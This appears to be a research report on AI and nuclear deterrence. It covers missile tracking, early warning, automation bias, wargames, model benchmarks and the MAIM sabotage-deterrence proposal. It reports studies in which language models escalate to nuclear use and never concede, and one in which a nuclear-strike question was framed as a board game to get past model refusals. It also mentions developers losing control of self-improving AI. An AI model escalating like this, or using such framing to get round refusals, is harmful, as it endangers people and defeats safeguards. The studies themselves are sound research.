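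Until February 2026 the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, under rules that undercounted the weapons on bombers. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump told an interviewer in January, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted to involve other countries in a better agreement, according to the Quincy Institute. Two days after the treaty ended, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. No treaty followed, and in December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China.

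Washington wants any new agreement to cover China's build-up and all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, according to a bibliography by CGSR (2026), a research centre at an American weapons laboratory. Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no date. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

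China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. A freeze would make American superiority permanent, and an equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up more than 80 per cent of its stockpile. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, since inspectors who counted the weapons could learn where to find them. American officials instead add China's arsenal to Russia's, for a total of about 5,000 warheads, because they have to deter both countries together.

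Beijing has proposed a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, doubts that such a promise would be credible enough. Writing in Foreign Affairs in 2026, Zhao suggested starting with more openness about short-range nuclear weapons, because a regional war would be most likely to involve them.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Lieber and Press calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. If silos no longer protect missiles, countries have to hide them. China and Russia put some of their missiles on trucks, and the United States keeps a large share of its warheads on submarines.

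AI could help an attacker find truck-mounted missile launchers by combining satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow each one. Horowitz replies that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough to destroy it. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by then. The attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country, pass the positions to its weapons, and keep updating them while the other side tried to hide its launchers. Faster missiles make this easier. If a missile arrives in ten minutes, the same truck will have moved less than seven kilometres, and a few nuclear warheads might be enough to cover the roads it could have taken.

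Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes the broader objection that AI can also help the side that is hiding. The same methods that recognise a launcher can help to design a decoy that looks, moves and transmits like one. If 100 launchers travel among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker has to hit 1,000 targets. Geist expects AI to add at least as much confusion to war as it removes. The argument depends largely on how convincing the decoys are, because one that fools a camera may not fool radar, and analysts can also watch which trucks return to a nuclear base.

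Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three technologies that might be combined to find and track them. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers might spot one as deep as 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Once the satellites had found a submarine, underwater drones would have to follow it.

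Horowitz doubts the drones could do this. They have to be quiet, carry enough power for long voyages, and report what they find through water that blocks most signals. Watching even the narrow passages that Chinese submarines use to reach the open ocean would take a very large number of sensors, and progress would depend on batteries and electronics as well as AI. China has also given its submarines a longer-range missile, the JL-3, which reduces their need to use those passages.

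### How many missiles have to survive

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is that probability raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
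| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attack that destroys 90 per cent of the launchers still leaves about ten missiles to fire back. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single missile could destroy a city. Very few political aims are worth that risk, as Kennedy decided during the Cuban missile crisis.

The attacker also cannot rehearse the real operation, so it has to rely on its own estimate. If its experts promise 99.9 per cent and the true figure is 99, the chance of retaliation is 63 per cent instead of 10. Missile defence gives the attacker some room for error. If it stops four out of five surviving missiles and the true figure is still 99 per cent, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 63 to 18 per cent.

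Real outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one satellite network tracks all 100 launchers. On nine days out of ten it works perfectly and the attacker destroys every launcher, but on the tenth it fails and they all survive. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed and the average number of survivors is still ten, but the chance that none survives has risen from 0.003 per cent to 90 per cent.

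This is a terrible gamble for the attacker, because the other 10 per cent of the time it faces 100 missiles. But the defender can take false comfort from the number of its launchers if they all depend on the same hiding method or radio link. Keeping submarines and silos as well as trucks protects against that, since one discovery is unlikely to expose all three.

### False alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had been only about 50 percent sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered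 the false alarm.

Petrov's system did not use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples. A modern version might, and Horowitz points out that it would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks because there are no real ones. An enemy might also feed it false signals. Governments that trusted the system too much could employ fewer watch officers, or the officers might stop looking for reasons to doubt it. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, says there is as much potential for nuclear accidents now as during the Cold War.

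Even an excellent warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. About 99 out of 100 alarms will be false. In a severe crisis, when leaders put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, an alarm from the same system has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. An officer is therefore most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous. AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but it would not remove this effect.

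The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it could recognise a launch a few minutes sooner, giving leaders more time to look for other evidence. Horowitz also thinks militaries have strong reasons to test such a system thoroughly and keep people in charge of it, because they want control over their most destructive weapons. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports using language models to study how crises might escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

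So far, governments seem to be using AI mainly for supporting tasks in their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda assume that its main uses are maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, although the subject is very secret. In 2024 the American analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote that AI in nuclear command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that this use was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence and office work. They also saw modest progress in China's 2024 agreement with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

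### Wars at machine speed

AI may also affect nuclear forces by speeding up conventional war. If AI helps one side strike as quickly as American forces did in Iran, the other side may fear losing its missiles and its government before its leaders can make a considered decision. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed, or by authorizing local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both steps strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but they also make it easier for a false alarm or a frightened officer to start a nuclear war.

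Horowitz argues that this danger may be smaller than it looks, because nuclear powers have always planned for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly, and losing one does not by itself destroy their nuclear weapons. This argument is much weaker for China, which keeps some of its nuclear and conventional forces together, than for a country that keeps them separate.

### Nuclear weapons without crews

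In 2018 Putin announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that could carry a large nuclear weapon across an ocean. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. An uncrewed submarine might stay at sea for years, and an uncrewed bomber could stay in the air for weeks if refuelled. This could make retaliation more reliable for a country with few nuclear weapons, because its weapons would spend less time in ports and on airfields where an enemy could destroy them.

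An uncrewed weapon has nobody on board to question a mistaken order or notice that something has gone wrong. It also needs either a communications link, which an enemy could jam, or enough independence to act without one. The United States decided to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of its bomber force said, "I like the man in the loop". Horowitz expects most governments to make the same choice, but admits that Russia is a large exception.

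Authoritarian governments may have a political reason to choose differently. Leaders who fear a coup may prefer machines to soldiers who could refuse an order or turn against them. Horowitz suggests that such leaders might accept more risk from AI in their nuclear forces to limit how many people control launch decisions.

### Shared forces and attacks on command

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 launchers because they threaten American ships and bases. Software that recognises the launcher in a photograph cannot determine which warhead is on the missile. If the United States struck the launchers, Chinese leaders might conclude that it had begun to attack their nuclear forces, whatever its commanders intended. Satellites and communications networks that serve both conventional and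 nuclear forces present the same problem.

Two recent conflicts suggest that governments can tolerate some attacks on bases with nuclear roles. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have such roles, and both countries took care to avoid escalation. The following month Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and attacked several bases for nuclear-capable bombers. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, describes the raid in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Ukraine said it had destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

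Gottemoeller concludes that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing some of its force, and that deterrence by denial, such as better protection for air bases, may become more valuable. The raid is good evidence that nuclear weapons do not reliably prevent conventional attacks, even on nuclear forces, but it does little to show that anyone could disarm a nuclear power this way. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's strategic bomber fleet at around 67 aircraft before 2025 and about 60 afterwards, and Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so its leaders might react more strongly to losing a few.

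A cyberattack on nuclear command could be worse than losing launchers, because one attack might stop every surviving weapon from receiving an order to fire. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably could not take over a nuclear warning system outright, but might use AI tools that find software flaws to delay or confuse the system, or to make its owners trust it less. The same tools help defenders, and the Pentagon has begun to use AI to protect its nuclear command networks. The attacker would also have to succeed on the first attempt, against old, partly isolated systems that it could not fully test.

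Fear of such an attack can lead to dangerous automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to preserve its ability to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the launch order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

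Nobody can test a whole nuclear command system under real crisis conditions. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no existing model or simulation captures such a system's full complexity, and recommends caution for that reason.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

In a 2026 article, Horowitz tries to explain how the optimists and the pessimists about AI and nuclear stability could both be right. The article compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works, and divides the relationship between the two into three periods.

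In the first period, users expect too much of the technology and accept its output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and they shot down some of the aircraft. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous period for nuclear weapons, because a government might depend on an unreliable warning system or take risks in a crisis if it believes that AI can find its rival's missiles.

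Accidents and disappointments then lead to a trust gap, when the technology has improved but users no longer trust it. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though faster breech-loaders were already good enough to use. The nuclear danger during this period is that officers ignore software that could have shown them an alarm was false. A small trust gap may still be useful because it encourages officers to check the software's output.

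In the third period, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the technology can do. Training can help people reach this period sooner. A serious accident can send them back to distrust, so the three periods do not have to occur in order.

The model implies that risk is highest when AI progresses at an intermediate pace. If progress is very slow, militaries will not think the technology is ready to use, and if it is very fast, the technology may become reliable before much goes wrong. In between, a system can be impressive enough to deploy but still fail in ways its users do not expect. Some of Maven's users may have been in that position before the school strike in Minab.

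Learning how far to trust an AI system will be especially difficult in nuclear warning, because the officers who watch for nuclear attacks have never seen one. Pilots learn how far to trust an autopilot over thousands of flights. Warning officers can learn from false alarms and exercises how the system behaves when there is no attack, but they may never find out how it performs during a real one.

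Horowitz also claims that governments sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will be more careful with AI. A country with submarines that nobody can find has little to gain from an automatic launch system. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, because an enemy could plausibly destroy their weapons or leaders before they could retaliate.

Russia is the hardest case for the claim, because it has the world's largest nuclear stockpile and also the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional forces, which are weaker than America's and may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Another possible explanation is that Russia may be less confident in its command system than in its missiles. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads in the 1980s, but it developed Perimeter because it feared that an attack on Moscow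 would leave nobody able to order their use.

### China's second strike

China's confidence in its ability to retaliate is probably rising. It used to rely on a small force that was hard to find and slow to use. It now has hundreds of silos, more mobile missiles and a submarine on almost continuous patrol, possibly carrying nuclear warheads. If Horowitz's second claim is right, this should make China less willing to take risks with AI. China's agreement to the 2024 pledge on human control fits the claim, since Horowitz expects insecure countries to avoid such promises. But it is weak evidence because nobody can check whether a country is keeping the pledge.

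China's efforts to make its nuclear forces safer could have the opposite effect. It is building an early-warning system, and Kristensen and Korda report that it is developing a posture similar to that of the United States and Russia, which keep missiles on high alert so they can launch before an attack destroys them. China still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, which makes an accidental launch very unlikely. If it moves more of them onto missiles and plans to launch on warning, its safety will depend on new sensors and on officers with little experience of false alarms. Horowitz's first period, overconfidence, would then come at an especially dangerous time.

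China's political system also makes its choices hard to predict. The Communist Party wants close control over nuclear weapons, which is a reason not to delegate decisions to a machine. But the same wish could make AI attractive if it reduced the number of officers between Xi and the missiles.

If Washington gets much better at tracking Chinese launchers and also builds Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system, Chinese leaders will have more reason to doubt that they could retaliate after an American first strike. They may respond by building more warheads and adopting faster launch procedures. The United States could then face a more dangerous Chinese arsenal even if it never intended to strike first.

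### Could a large lead in AI disarm a rival?

Pimpale, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most ambitious case that AI threatens deterrence. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to prevent launch on warning and destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos. It would also have to stop any missiles that survived, and its leaders would have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost has been the main obstacle to meeting these requirements, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s.

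The argument depends on how much it costs one side to counter each weapon the other adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, building more interceptors would make sense. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors, while its rival paid the old prices for new missiles and silos. Pimpale also thinks the taboo against using nuclear weapons could weaken. Lieber and Press had argued that accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that an attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

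Pimpale's numbers do not fully support the conclusion. Pimpale predicts that AI could reduce military costs about tenfold, but the interceptor example requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even that is ambitious given Pimpale's evidence from two rocket companies, where research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper production, including cheaper parts such as star trackers, which satellites use to determine their orientation. Pimpale says these can cost over $100,000, although their components may be worth only a few thousand.

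Building the capability would also take time. Pimpale's longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. China's models are only months behind, so it could have similar AI long before the United States finished building. The United States has a larger lead in compute, which might let it put far more AI engineers to work, but the satellites would still need factories and launches, and China would see the launches.

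This technical case is therefore unproven, but belief in it could cause trouble well before anyone could carry out a disarming attack. A government that expected to lose its second-strike capability in ten years would have reasons to build more missiles now, put them on higher alert and interfere with its rival's satellites or AI programme. In the threshold model, that expectation would make continued peace less attractive.

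Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the compute that militaries use for research, but doubts that the leading country would sign one if only its rival would benefit. This may underestimate what the leader has to lose without a treaty, because its cities are in greater danger if the rival responds with more missiles and a policy of launch on warning. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972 for much the same reason.

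## Wargames and experiments on AI and escalation, 2020–2026

Most arguments about AI and nuclear stability rest on reasoning, because nobody has been able to study a nuclear crisis in which AI played a large part. Researchers have simulated crises instead, at first with human players and since 2024 with language models too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes one fear behind this work, that of "flash wars" in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can stop them.

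### RAND's "thinking machines"

RAND described an early wargame on AI and escalation in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. People played China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, has published an account of the moves.

The American players began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI command system. It did little damage because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. American and Japanese warships then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to fully automatic. China only watched the exercises. Its AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players could not understand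 why.

When the blockade failed, China began submarine attacks on shipping. It sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

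In RAND's wargame, China let machines make many of its decisions while keeping people on its ships. RAND considered this the more dangerous arrangement, because machines left little time to correct a mistake and deaths among the crews created pressure to retaliate. The United States and Japan mostly kept decisions with people and used uncrewed ships, which carried less risk of escalation but left China to decide when to escalate.

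RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A government can lose a drone without feeling that it has to retaliate, which could make a crisis safer, but its rival knows this and may be more willing to shoot the drone down.

To show resolve, some players changed how much autonomy their weapons had. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. A single game cannot show how often any of this would happen, since other players might have ignored the AI's advice about the destroyer.

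### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is easier to measure than escalation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

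People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often sensible. The figures therefore measure reliance on AI better than they measure bias.

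In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

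The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent). The extent of testing made little difference to the young people in the public sample.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' results, though they could not prove it. Timing may also have played a part, because the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. Recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about new technology, as the researchers point out, but three years of using chatbots may still have taught people to doubt a machine's output.

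The two groups seemed equally likely to reject correct advice, each doing so in about 45 per cent of trials. That count probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already right. Only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so people would otherwise have had to reject nine-tenths of it.

Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded correct information from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

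Identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from watching for a nuclear attack. But Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, which is still worrying for nuclear warning.

### Language models as players

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first studies of language models in international crises. They tested five models in a game with eight invented countries. In each run, a single model played all eight, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious reason, and some began arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to make it safe and helpful,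 so its behaviour is weak evidence of how products on sale would behave.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people in a wargame about a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The crisis involved an American carrier group, Chinese militia boats and a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played the game, and the models played it separately. The game had no nuclear option. In its briefing for what appears to be the same game, the Hoover Institution (2023) asked players to respect the rules even where these seemed unrealistic.

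The experts and the models chose broadly similar responses, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and the instructions. The models also played much the same way whether the researchers described the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This makes them poor stand-ins for a particular government, whose decisions may depend heavily on who makes them.

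Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models several times.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

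In each turn the models assessed their opponent and predicted its next move. They then announced an intended move and chose their actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, with 30 options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe by accident, which the opponent could not distinguish from a deliberate choice.

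At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened to attack the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated nuclear moves that GPT-5.2 had already made.

Threats seldom restrained the opponent. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using the weapons. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

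GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, and threatened a nuclear move without carrying it out. On the next turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a large set of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

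When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear alerts and posturing, although one was slowly losing territory. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Each model played itself only once, but the contrast suggests that restraint can work when both sides practise it. The other models mostly responded to GPT-5.2's restraint by pushing harder.

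The rules partly explain why the models escalated so often. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules therefore penalized concessions and offered no agreement to negotiate in return. The low success rate of threats is also weak evidence against deterrence in general. Most of these games began with one side already pressing for advantage, so they tested whether a threat could make a rival back down. Deterrence is meant to prevent the challenge, which is usually easier.

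A related objection is that the Cold War setting led the models to copy Cold War behaviour. Payne replies that each model played both countries and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. This is a good answer to the charge that the roles dictated the results, but it does not answer the objection about the rules, because all three models played under the same scoring.

Payne offers two explanations for why the models used nuclear weapons so readily, though no simulation can show which is right. The models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962, or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since it has been tested by few severe crises in only 80 years of nuclear history.

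In a 2025 survey experiment with British politicians and members of the public, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that a nuclear threat was more believable if an automated system would carry it out. Automation would also make it harder for the leader who made the threat to back down. The added credibility gives governments another reason to automate retaliation, despite the danger of accidents.

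### Two later tests of nuclear advice

Two studies in August 2026 tested models as advisers, though neither repeated Payne's games. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final round of an invented contest over a resource. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions said the country's leaders expected to win. Touchent presented the problem as an academic board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

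Each model faced the decision 30 times in each situation and language. The table shows the launch rates of four of the models, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

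When the models reasoned in Japanese, they more often mentioned moral duty and the loss of life, neither of which was in the instructions. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. To separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning language, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet a question in English and told it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

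Sonnet launched in only 40 per cent of runs in the same situation when it was given no instruction about how to think. Adding one sentence that told it to reason in English, and did not mention war, more than doubled the launch rate. The instruction changed its advice about as much as switching languages did.

In a second, much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The study is a project of CSIS and the data company Scale AI. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

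Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The rate for China was just below Britain's. These differences may reflect countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

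Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to choose a nuclear option. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

The arms-control questions are the most direct evidence on détente. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with agreements about 70 per cent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers. The follow-up test makes these refusals look less hostile. When models could reject all the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. This resembles real negotiations, in which governments rarely accept limits without asking for inspection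 or something in return.

### One model in three studies

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies of nuclear decisions, with very different results.

| Study and situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | every game |
| Touchent, final round, no retaliation possible, in English | every run |
| Jensen and colleagues, single crisis questions | under 2% of answers |

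Part of the difference comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in another. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once, still far below the 95 per cent that Payne found. The scoring and the deadlines probably account for much of the remaining difference.

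Touchent's results do not establish that GPT-5.2 holds back only when it faces a threat of retaliation, which would be evidence that deterrence works on AI models. Touchent's contest was also in its last round, which could explain the model's behavior. In Payne's games, a deadline was enough to make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons against a rival that could retaliate. A fair test would change only the rival's ability to retaliate.

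People and models both misread signals in these experiments. The American players in RAND's game could not make sense of the Chinese destroyer, and Gemini wrongly predicted GPT-5.2's next move from its earlier restraint. Models and people differ most clearly on nuclear use and concessions, but that comparison is between models playing a game and leaders in real crises, whose cities were at risk. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the questions they gave the models, but they recommend doing so.

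None of the models had authority to launch anything, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a model shapes the advice that reaches a leader. It is uncertain how far officials would follow a model's recommendations. The West Point cadets resisted most of the algorithm's wrong answers, but they could check those against a picture, and nobody can check a recommendation about a nuclear threat that way. An aide who asked a model only once would also not know whether it would give the same answer again.

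## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, 2025–2026

In the experiments with language models, the crises were about territory or resources. A crisis could also start over AI itself, if one country seemed close to building superintelligence and its rival was afraid to let it finish. In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a form of deterrence for this situation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would expect the other to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI, so neither would try. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

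### Why a rival would not stand by

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in a reply to critics. If only one country had AI scientists and engineers better than any human, it could develop weapons faster than its rivals could respond to them, and it might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. A promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure anyone, because the country could break it once nobody could resist.

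The most likely route to such a lead is what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming. People would have little oversight of the process, so the developer might lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its rivals too. A rival would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether it expected the developer to keep control of the AI or lose it.

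The threatened state would begin with espionage. It could then covertly interfere with the training of a model, launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are realistic because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, conspicuous buildings, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposed ways to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond. They would learn to distinguish those projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), they would also build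 data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. Later they could add inspections and other verification.

At first it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complained in April 2025 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender of the MAIM paper replied under their article that it was both. The defender argued that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and would have good reason to, and that they should keep those projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

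### How MAIM differs from MAD

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but sabotage under MAIM differs from retaliation under MAD in timing and purpose.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When the threatened state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the other side loses | Its cities | Its project |
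| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What has to survive | Forces for retaliation | The means of sabotage |

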